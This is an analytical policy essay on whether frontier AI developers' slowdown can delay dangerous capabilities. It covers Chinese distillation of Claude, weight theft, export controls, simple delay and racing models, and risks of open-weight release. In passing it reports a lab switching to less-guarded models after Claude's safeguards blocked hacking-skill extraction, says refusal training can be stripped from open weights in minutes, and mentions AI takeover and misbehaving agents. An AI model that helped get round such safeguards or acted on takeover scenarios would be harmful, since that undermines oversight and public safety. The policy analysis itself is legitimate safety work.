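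The companies have said little. None of the three accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a Chinese state newspaper's request for comment in June. When Nature published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, DeepSeek denied deliberately training on OpenAI's outputs but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained some. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the American advisory groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures.

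Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic also uses distillation as an argument for the chip controls it has long supported. It identifies who ran the distillation campaigns from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but the underlying logs are private. But several American companies have given detailed and similar accounts, and those who replied have mostly defended distillation as normal. Large-scale distillation very probably took place, though it is far less certain how much the Chinese models gained from it.

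### What distillation is worth

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges reported in February contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. DeepSeek used an estimated 6.4 billion tokens for the supervised part of R1's training, in which a model imitates good answers. At the same number of tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 trillion tokens. Not all of this became training data. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected.

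The volume of distilled data doesn't show how much it helped a model. A direct test would train the same model with and without that data, but CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and science and worse at abstract puzzles, which could mean that their developers copied the skills that are easiest to copy, or that they put scarce resources into the skills that sell.

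According to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred researchers from distilling competitors' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result. This indirectly suggests that distillation is useful to a well-funded Chinese laboratory, but that such a laboratory can do without it.

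Withholding a model from the public almost completely prevents others from distilling it. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which are not available to the general public. Safeguards on a public model work less well, because a distiller can switch to another model. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, which it judged to be less protected. Withholding or safeguarding one model therefore doesn't stop followers from learning from whichever strong model is least guarded.

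Blocking access completely is difficult. Anthropic now shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning, encrypts the original and requires identification from suspicious accounts. But resellers replace banned accounts quickly, and when customers reach Claude through a cloud provider, privacy promises may keep Anthropic from seeing what they ask. Lawfare considers the reseller market too profitable to disappear and sees more promise in penalties against named companies. Yet in June 2026 the US government dropped a reported plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. Even if access were blocked completely, Chinese developers would keep their earlier gains, since they can distil one another's open models.

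### Theft and the movement of researchers

A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief could run the model, remove its safeguards and distil it using its full output probabilities. But the weights don't contain the training recipe, so the thief would still have to work out how to build the next model. Stolen research notes or code could help with that.

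The American allegations against DeepSeek and Moonshot concern distillation, not stolen weights. In January 2026, however, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese technology firms. Companies can restrict which employees have access to the weights and limit how fast data can leave their systems. Parrack, citing RAND research, doubts that the leading laboratories are on course to withstand a determined state without government help. Slower development could give them time to improve their security, so restraint might make theft harder even as it shortens the lead.

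Security systems cannot stop researchers from taking what they know to a new employer. Someone who has trained a frontier model knows which ideas failed and can use that knowledge in a new job within weeks, though it goes out of date quickly. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead AI model research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent. Researchers also move between American companies; Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, came from OpenAI. Long notice periods can slow such moves, but California, where most of the American laboratories are, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

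DeepSeek would still have most of its staff without the researchers who returned from abroad. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had studied and worked only in China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution.

### What the outside developers invented

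DeepSeek's best-known inventions make large models cheaper to train and run. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, because part of the network sends each token to a few specialised groups of parameters called experts. Others had invented this general approach, known as mixture of experts, but DeepSeek divided the experts more finely and found a better way to spread work among them. It also introduced multi-head latent attention, which compresses the data a model stores about the text it has already processed. In DeepSeek-V2, this reduced the memory needed for that data by 93% compared with the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model.

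Its main contribution to reinforcement learning is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which it published in February 2024, before o1. The model writes several answers to the same problem and each gets a reward r. Training then strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage:

A_i = (r_i − average of r) / standard deviation of r

If one answer in eight is correct, it gets a large positive advantage and the other seven get small negative ones. The standard method needed a second large model to predict how well each attempt would do, and GRPO replaces that model with the average score of the group. DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned to reason without being shown worked examples during this training. Its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%.

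Moonshot improved the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters at each step of training. Keller Jordan, an American researcher, had introduced an optimiser called Muon and tried it on small models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Moonshot's researchers adapted it to large models and reported that it needed about half the compute of the usual method. They then added a technique to keep training stable and trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden failure.

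Other developers took up these methods quickly. Moonshot based K2 on the design of DeepSeek V3, Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 with Muon, and Mistral and Nvidia have used GRPO for reasoning models. The founder network's laboratories can read the same papers, but their secrecy makes it impossible to say how much they have borrowed. These shared methods are the best evidence for the sceptic's claim that outsiders would advance even if the leaders slowed down. DeepSeek and Moonshot could still invent methods and publish them for everyone else.

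### Chips and export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most powerful AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version for China with slower connections between chips, which the US government banned in 2023. In January 2026 the Commerce Department partly loosened the rules and began to consider licences case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, with a limit on volume and testing in the United States before shipment. Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell chips remained off limits. Beijing has also pressed Chinese companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips and more domestic ones.

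Chinese developers can get around the American rules through smuggling, remote access to hardware in other countries, and domestic production, according to CNAS. An earlier CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Renting is simpler, because the export rules mainly govern where chips are, and a developer in Beijing can use a data centre in Malaysia over the internet. Distillation also reduces the number of chips a developer needs, because the teacher model's owner supplies the computing power that generates the training data. Tighter chip controls may therefore encourage more distillation.

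The controls have not kept China from training strong models, but there is good evidence that they hurt. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. Moonshot also estimated that losing computing abroad would double the time between its major models. According to Just Security, the Federal Reserve estimated in October 2025 that the United States had 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. Parrack later estimated nine to one. CNAS believes the gap is growing, but these two estimates don't show that, because their methods may differ.

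Scarcity has also produced better engineering. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s and wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved over their slow connections. It is impossible to know whether DeepSeek would have done this with plenty of faster chips, but the restriction gave it a strong reason to.

Chinese chips have been more useful for running finished models than for training new ones. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had repeatedly failed to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's Ascend chips and had gone back to Nvidia's. In January 2026 Zhipu announced an image model trained entirely on Huawei hardware, so training on domestic chips is possible, at least for smaller systems. Supply is also limited. A US official estimated that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market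 but restrict their access to the machines they need to supply it. So far the controls seem to have limited how many experiments Chinese developers can run and how many customers they can serve more than how good a single model can be.

### Better algorithms or more compute

A model can improve because its developer uses more compute or because it uses compute better. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on a common scale and compared models' abilities with the compute used to train them. They estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If a leader needs compute C to reach some level, a developer that gets there t months later with the methods of that day needs about

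C × 6^(−t/12)

The formula predicts that matching a model takes 64% of the original compute after three months and 26% after nine. This explains much of how followers with far fewer chips stay close, though it may not explain everything. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking passed Claude 3.7 Sonnet after nine months with an estimated eighth of the compute, about half of what the formula predicts. Distillation, unusually good engineering or errors in the estimates could each account for the difference.

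Kaplan, who has seen a leading laboratory's internal figures, writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outside estimates have typically been too high. About 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 40% of their peak speed, could perform 10^26 operations in five months. A large Chinese company can plausibly assemble that many chips, so compute for a final training run is less of a barrier than the national totals suggest.

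Yet Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Laboratories find better algorithms by running large numbers of experiments, most of which fail, and the compute used to train the successful model doesn't include those experiments. A follower that learns the result from a paper, a former employee or a stolen file can skip most of them, but one that has to rediscover the result must run the experiments itself, with fewer chips.

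## How much delay the leaders' restraint can buy

Amodei concedes, in a passage Berkowitz quotes, that pacing among democracies "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over China. We can use that limit to estimate the delay in months with simple arithmetic. The estimate depends at least as much on how the outside developers respond as on how much the leaders slow down.

### A simple model of delay

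The following model is only an illustration. Suppose that a dangerous capability lies D months ahead of the leaders at their normal pace, which counts as 1. The leaders slow to a pace r. The outside developers start L months behind and advance at a pace q on the same scale. The leaders then need D/r months to reach the capability, and the outsiders need (D + L)/q. It first arrives after

T = min(D/r, (D + L)/q)

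months, and restraint has delayed it by T − D.

This example uses D = 12 months, the hopeful end of Amodei's range for a swarm able to take over the internet, and L = 6 months, the middle of the estimated range for the outsiders' lag. Amodei's figure for the lag is slightly higher. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his remark that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

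If nobody slows down, the leaders reach the capability in month 12. At half speed (r = 0.5), they reach it in month 24. Outsiders who keep their usual pace (q = 1) catch up with them in month 12, lead from then on, and reach the capability in month 18. The leaders' restraint therefore delays the capability by six months, and an outsider gets it first.

At two-thirds of their normal speed, the leaders also arrive in month 18. The delay is still six months, but nobody overtakes them. Slowing further adds no delay and loses them the lead. With q = 1, the slowest pace at which the leaders avoid being overtaken is D/(D + L) of normal speed, which is 80% for a three-month lead and 57% for a nine-month lead.

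Even if the leaders stopped altogether, outsiders working at full pace would still arrive after D + L months, so the leaders' restraint can buy a delay of at most L months.

A company that slows down alone faces a tighter limit, because its closest competitor is usually another member of the founder network, level with it or only a few months behind. Anthropic's six-week training delay and its 14-day wait probably both fit within that limit. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, multiplies the 14 days by six further model generations to get 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Even that figure assumes that nothing else advances during the waits. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Six of those would add up to 12 to 18 months, more than the whole lead, but the real delay would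 be shorter because researchers could keep working with older models in the meantime.

### Progress that outsiders borrow

The assumption that outsiders advance independently is doubtful, given how much they take from the leaders' papers, models and former staff. Let d be the share of their progress that comes from the leaders. When the leaders slow down, that share shrinks in proportion:

q = 1 − d(1 − r)

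With d = 0.5 and the leaders at half speed, q is 0.75. The outsiders then need 18/0.75 = 24 months, the same as the leaders. The delay doubles to 12 months, and the outsiders still don't overtake the leaders. In general, the longest delay the leaders can cause without being overtaken is L/(1 − d).

| Share of outsiders' progress that comes from the leaders (d) | Longest delay with a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead | With a 9-month lead |
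|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |

If the leaders are six months ahead and outsiders get half of their progress from them, the leaders' restraint can give Amodei the extra year he hopes for. If outsiders get three-quarters of their progress from the leaders, it can give him two years.

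*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument without the algebra. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal, so China would slow down too.

Nobody has measured d, and it is easy to overstate. tilmanr and Schaeffer include smuggled chips in what Chinese developers get from the United States, but those chips work just as well when American laboratories slow down, so they shouldn't count toward d. A developer's own engineering shouldn't count either. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening*, reports that analysts attribute part of the narrowing gap to Chinese efficiency rather than to training on American models.

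Outsiders also might not slow down immediately, because they could keep learning for a while from models the leaders had already released. If they kept their full pace for six months and then slowed to 0.75 of it, they would arrive in month 22, two months before leaders working at half speed.

The same arithmetic is a good argument for better security. If the leaders could stop all the borrowing, outsiders with d = 0.5 would advance at half speed whatever the leaders did, and would need 36 months. The leaders could then slow to a third of their normal pace without falling behind.

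### Customers, money and staff

Restraint could also speed up outsiders. When a leading company delays its next model, some customers, investors and researchers may move to a competitor that hasn't slowed. If this raises the outsiders' pace to 1.2, they arrive in month 15, and the leaders' restraint has delayed the dangerous capability by only three months. At 1.5 there is no delay, and at any faster pace the capability arrives earlier than it would have without restraint.

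| Case (D = 12, L = 6) | r | q | Leaders arrive | Outsiders arrive | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody holds back | 1 | 1 | Month 12 | Month 18 | None |
| Leaders at half speed, outsiders independent | 0.5 | 1 | Month 24 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Leaders at two-thirds speed, outsiders independent | 0.67 | 1 | Month 18 | Month 18 | 6 months |
| Half speed, outsiders borrow half their progress | 0.5 | 0.75 | Month 24 | Month 24 | 12 months |
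| Half speed, outsiders gain 20% | 0.5 | 1.2 | Month 24 | Month 15 | 3 months |
| Half speed, outsiders borrow half and gain 20% | 0.5 | 0.9 | Month 24 | Month 20 | 8 months |

If the speed of research grows roughly with the square root of compute, as Parrack's estimates imply, a developer needs about 44% more research compute to go 20% faster. Chinese companies that gained customers would have the money, but they might not be able to buy the chips. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), China has enough compute for individual high-priority projects, but its limited total restricts how many models its companies can train at once and how widely they can deploy them. Serving new customers also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Meta and Amazon face no export controls, so they could more easily use revenue from a leader's lost customers to expand their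 research.

The model includes only the fastest outsider, so the number of outsiders also matters. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. One laboratory that gained a lot from a slowdown would be enough to shorten the delay, even if most of the others gained nothing.

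The evidence since September 2026 is still limited. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only three months after K3, and on Raschka's measure it was closer to the frontier than K3 had been. This is consistent with outsiders gaining, but Moonshot had probably done much of the work before the lab heads spoke, and its lag was almost back to the old level by early December. OpenAI also cancelled a release over safety concerns in late September, which may have made its followers look closer than they were.

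Market shares can't yet show whether customers will leave a developer that holds back. Anthropic delayed a model it had not begun to train, and Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that its current models remain available, so customers have had little reason to leave. A second measure may give them more reason. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter commentary on Amodei's second essay, lists a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

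Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading after the announcement, having dipped below their offering price of $83 the week before. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that investors leave a company as soon as it slows down. The one earlier precedent is less encouraging, since OpenAI took the chatbot market while Anthropic held Claude back in 2022.

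### Where the model breaks down

The formula for borrowed progress fails once outsiders take the lead, because they cannot borrow from companies behind them. Suppose d = 0.5 and the leaders slow to a quarter of their normal speed. The formula gives q = 0.625 and an arrival in month 29. But the outsiders would catch up with the leaders in month 16, then continue at half their normal speed and not arrive until month 32. They might arrive sooner if they started doing the research that copying had made unnecessary. The former leaders could also begin learning from the outsiders' papers and open weights.

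Constant speeds are unrealistic too. AI now does part of the research that improves it, so a developer's pace probably rises with the quality of its own best model. The dangerous capability could be much closer than a steady trend suggests, and six months could eventually mean a far larger difference in capability than it does now.

Another problem is that the model uses a single lead, L. Bauschard (2026) argues in *The Race to What?* that a country can lead in hacking, robotics, manufacturing or the adoption of AI without leading in the others, and that an advantage matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. In the model, L should be the lead in the dangerous capability itself. If that capability is hacking, six to nine months is a better guess than three, but that estimate would be weak evidence of how long restraint could delay a different danger.

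The model also treats a capability as having arrived when any developer has it, even if the developer keeps it locked away. This matters for a proposal that the blogger Scott Alexander calls plan C. The more careful companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safe, and release it just before less careful competitors caught up. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, opposes the plan. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues that it amounts in practice to the same thing as racing for American dominance. (SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the policy that Alexander rejects.)

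In the model, sprinting first neither gains nor loses time. With d = 0.5, leaders who run at full speed for 12 months, then stop and seal off their work, have another 12 months before outsiders arrive in month 24. Leaders who go at half speed from the start also have until month 24. The sprinters have the dangerous system throughout the second year. Being able to study it is a considerable advantage, but they also have to keep it from escaping or being stolen.

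### How a race discourages caution

The delay model takes each developer's speed as given. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead examines how much caution competing teams would choose. Its result helps explain why a lead matters for safety even when nobody has agreed to slow down.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care which team succeeds, to 1, where it considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

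Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. They did this for three states of knowledge:

- Teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Every team chooses s = µ/(en), or full safety if that exceeds 1.
- Each team knows only its own capability, x. It chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1.
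- Everyone knows everything. The most capable team wins, and its safety is s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team.

The last result follows from the second team's choice. To overtake a leader with safety s, it would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its chance of success, and so its expected payoff, would equal that reduced safety. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader's safety were any higher, the second team would do better by reducing its own safety to win.

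Setting µ = 2 in the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here, with one exception. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. A higher µ always reduces the risk because it makes skill matter more relative to cutting corners.

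The race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because teams that know they are close together have the most reason to gamble. Public benchmarks put today's developers nearest to the case in which every team knows every other team's capability. In that case, a leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/e). A lead of 0.5 gives a 50% chance of disaster at full enmity and none at e = 0.5. This suggests that slowing down alone could be dangerous, because a smaller lead leaves less room for caution near the end. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), a post sponsored by the AI start-up Mechanize, reaches a similar conclusion from economics. It argues that safety takes money and time, which only companies with a lead and some market power can spare, so a pause by the leaders would let trailing companies catch up and push everyone towards riskier strategies.

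Friendship within the founder network would lower e only among its members. If the second-placed team is an outsider that the leaders fear, as Amodei fears a Chinese lead, competition between the top two teams may be as hostile as before. It could become more hostile if two friendly companies both slow down and an outsider takes second place.

The racing model leaves out much that matters here. Its teams choose only once, can't learn from one another, and can't make binding agreements, and the losers do no harm. Armstrong and colleagues do point out that coordination could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. The warning about information concerns knowledge of competitors' capabilities, so it counts less against embedded evaluators, who would mainly check competitors' safety, than against the published capability measurements that accompany Amodei's plan.

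### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

Contrary to Sacks, Parrack argues that the United States can pace its development without losing to China. With 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, a leading American laboratory could match the counterpart's speed using about 29% of its own compute and devote the rest to safety, security and customers. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as China does. By the same square-root rule, that would make an American laboratory about 1.4 times as fast while using 57% of its compute.

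Parrack's estimate that the full compute advantage makes American research about 1.9 times as fast also allows a rough guess at d. If compute were all that mattered, a Chinese laboratory working alone would advance at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the leaders' pace. Yet Chinese developers have stayed roughly seven months behind for years, so they have been moving about as fast as the leaders. Borrowing from the leaders is the obvious candidate for the other 47%. With d = 0.47 and a six-month lead, restraint could buy a little over 11 months. This guess is on the high side, because efficient engineering probably supplies some of the 47% and the compute gap may have been smaller in earlier years.

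Parrack adds that a steady pace may not slow the leaders much. By October 2026, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and the company had notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. A developer that rushes and suffers such setbacks may finish later than one that keeps a steady pace. If this is right, pacing does little harm to national security, but it also adds little delay, and its benefit lies in greater care along the way.

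Parrack considers three objections. One is that China could pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that concentrated compute matters more than national totals, and that China seems to have enough chips to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China, a fully pooled Chinese project would equal an American laboratory with one-ninth of the American total. A laboratory with a third of the American total would have three times as much as the Chinese project. China would also have to take chips from its other companies and from AI users, and the American government could respond by letting companies work together. The objection is serious for a single flagship model but weaker for a whole economy.

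Another is that export controls might fail while the United States is going slowly. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects the controls alone to fall well short of their aim, partly because of smuggling. However, Parrack's ninefold ratio already reflects years of leaky controls, so similar leakage would not overturn it, though a sudden repeal or a breakthrough in Chinese chipmaking might. Even then, China would need time to build data centres and fill them with chips, and the leaders could speed up again if they noticed. RAND and CSIS both think the controls could constrain China more as training runs grow, but Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic's recent models needed less compute than outsiders had thought makes that less certain.

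The third objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident. Parrack's fallback argument is that even if both sides had AI of equal quality, the United States could run about nine times as much of it, enough for several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. This is less reassuring if China is ahead, because numbers do not always make up for quality, and a model that is some months behind can be much less reliable. To reverse a slowdown quickly, the leaders therefore need good information about Chinese progress, including models that Chinese companies have not released.

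A larger lead gives the leaders more room for caution, but it also carries risks. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of Foreign Policy magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage.

On balance, Parrack makes a good case that the United States has room to slow down somewhat. The case is strongest if the leaders secure their models before they slow down.

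### What a few months are worth

Amodei, who saw little use for extra time in 2023, now considers current models an almost endless source of insight into what can go wrong. The value of a delay therefore depends on how much work people do during it.

Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff from the teams that make its models more capable to alignment, security and safeguards, and by Parekh's account it is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Six weeks of work by 100 people is 11 to 12 person-years. The company also reports that it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its models for much of the search. Security work of this kind seems well suited to a short delay, since engineers can finish a defined list of repairs, and it also protects the lead. But nobody knows how much alignment work remains, so nobody can tell whether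 six weeks would cover a tenth of it or a thousandth.

Moving compute away from capabilities research may help more than the delay itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies publish audited accounts of how they use their compute and then make this shift. In its invented example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the remainder goes to serving customers. The other research would get 2.75 times as much compute each month. Having 18 months instead of 12 would multiply that by another 1.5, for about four times as much compute in total before the dangerous capability arrived.

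Using the freed chips to serve more customers also makes restraint less costly, because the company keeps some of the revenue that outsiders would otherwise gain, at least until its models begin to look outdated.

Safety research helps only if the developer that reaches the capability first uses it. If the leaders work at half speed and outsiders are independent, an outsider reaches it first, in month 18, and can ignore everything the leaders learned. If the leaders work at two-thirds speed, they also reach it in month 18, with 18 months of safety work behind them. The delay is the same in both cases, but the second is clearly better. Publishing the safety results would narrow the difference if they are easy to apply and don't also help outsiders build stronger models.

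People who agree on the length of a delay can still disagree about its value. Decker sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years, and on that view the leaders would do better to save their lead until the danger is closer. Larsen and Dean think that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would add roughly a year before an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI keeps improving itself. They think even that would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. Häggström thinks that a company on course for disaster should stop, whatever its competitors do.

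A company could limit its risk by setting conditions for a pause in advance. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause that ends if other companies don't join it, with research staff working on alignment and products in the meantime. In the delay model, a complete stop of two months uses up two months of a six-month lead when outsiders are independent. If nobody follows and the company returns to full speed, the leaders reach the capability in month 14 rather than 12, still four months ahead of the outsiders. Irving admits that a conditional pause isn't simple to carry out, because the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding. Larsen and Dean would use their year mainly to put more durable rules in place, so for them its value depends more on governments than on laboratories.

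## Why a single release of open weights can defeat a shared refusal

The delay model gives the date when the first developer has a dangerous capability. For some dangers, such as hacking by criminals, the date when the public can use the capability matters more, and that depends on decisions about release. A partial slowdown in training still does some good because developers that continue at full speed have less to borrow, but a partial refusal to publish weights may do none.

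Suppose that developer i reaches a capability in month t_i and then keeps the weights private for h_i months. The public can download the capability from month

min(t_1 + h_1, t_2 + h_2, …, t_n + h_n)

If four developers reach a given capability in month 12 and never publish their weights, while a fifth reaches it in month 18 and publishes immediately, the capability becomes openly available in month 18. The four can't change that date by being stricter with their own weights. They would have to slow the fifth developer's progress or persuade it to withhold its weights too.

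### Why nobody can undo a release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, repair weak safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that taking down the download page slows the spread, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that the developer cannot make sure every copy receives a safety update.

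Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much once the weights are public. AISI found that, with current methods, anyone with the weights can undo such training in minutes using a few dozen examples.

Wrongly publishing a model is therefore a much worse mistake than wrongly withholding it. A developer that withholds a model can publish it a month later and lose only that month, but it can't undo publication.

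### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why mistaken releases are likely even among well-meaning people. In their model, each of n agents can take an action that affects everyone. Each wants to act only if the action does more good than harm, but nobody knows its true value. Everyone forms an estimate with a random error. If the action is harmful, an agent takes it by mistake when the error is large enough to make it look good. If that happens with probability p, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent acts is

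P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, P is about 23% for five developers and 54% for 15. If the errors follow a normal distribution, p is 5% when the harm is 1.64 times the standard deviation of the errors. For a milder harm of one standard deviation, p is 16%, and P rises to 58% for five developers and 93% for 15. Developers also face the decision again with each new generation of models. Over four generations, five developers with a 5% chance each time would have a 64% chance of at least one release.

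The risk grows with the number of developers who could release the weights, because the one with the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, even if the average estimate is sensible. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together the mechanism and published it.

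Companies also have commercial motives, which the model leaves out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic analysis of open-weight release, points out that publishing can win a company users and undercut a competitor's product while other people bear the harm from misuse. Withholding also benefits the company, through subscription revenue for example, so self-interest can favor either choice.

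An agent who knows about the unilateralist's curse can compensate by requiring a higher estimated benefit before acting. In one example from Bostrom and colleagues, the best threshold rises from 0.54 standard deviations above zero with two agents to 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues against treating the curse as a flaw of every such group, regardless of how its members reason. But the most optimistic developer has to make this correction, and the others can't force it to.

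Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have deferred too much to authority. Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, one of their examples, was as irreversible as a release of weights, so permanence alone doesn't make a unilateral act wrong, and it also matters how bad the worst outcome could be.

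### Whether developers decide independently

Developers read the same research, run similar tests and compete for the same customers, so their decisions are probably not independent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates groups of advisers whose errors have a common component. If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all of them will be wrong about five times in 100 million. If their underlying judgments have a correlation of 0.5, all of them will be wrong about 1.5% of the time.

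The same construction works for releases. Give each developer an inclination to publish that is partly common to all and partly its own, and keep each one's overall chance at 5%. The chance of at least one release is then:

| Correlation | 5 developers | 15 developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 23% | 54% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 30% |

If developers' mistakes are correlated, the chance that at least one of them releases its weights is lower, especially in large groups, but still substantial. The average number of releases doesn't change, so when releases do happen, several developers tend to make the same mistake together.

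The assumption that every developer has the same p is further from the truth. Some companies publish almost everything they make and others almost nothing. If four developers each have a 1% chance of publishing and a fifth has a 90% chance, the chance of a release is just over 90%. If the four rule it out completely, it is still 90%. If they stay at 1% and the fifth's chance halves to 45%, the total falls to 47%. Persuading one habitual publisher to hesitate therefore reduces the chance of a release far more than making the cautious companies stricter.

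National laws could bind developers that regularly publish weights, but Bostrom and colleagues note that the same problem would then arise between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an action is the most likely to allow it.

### Moonshot's partial restraint

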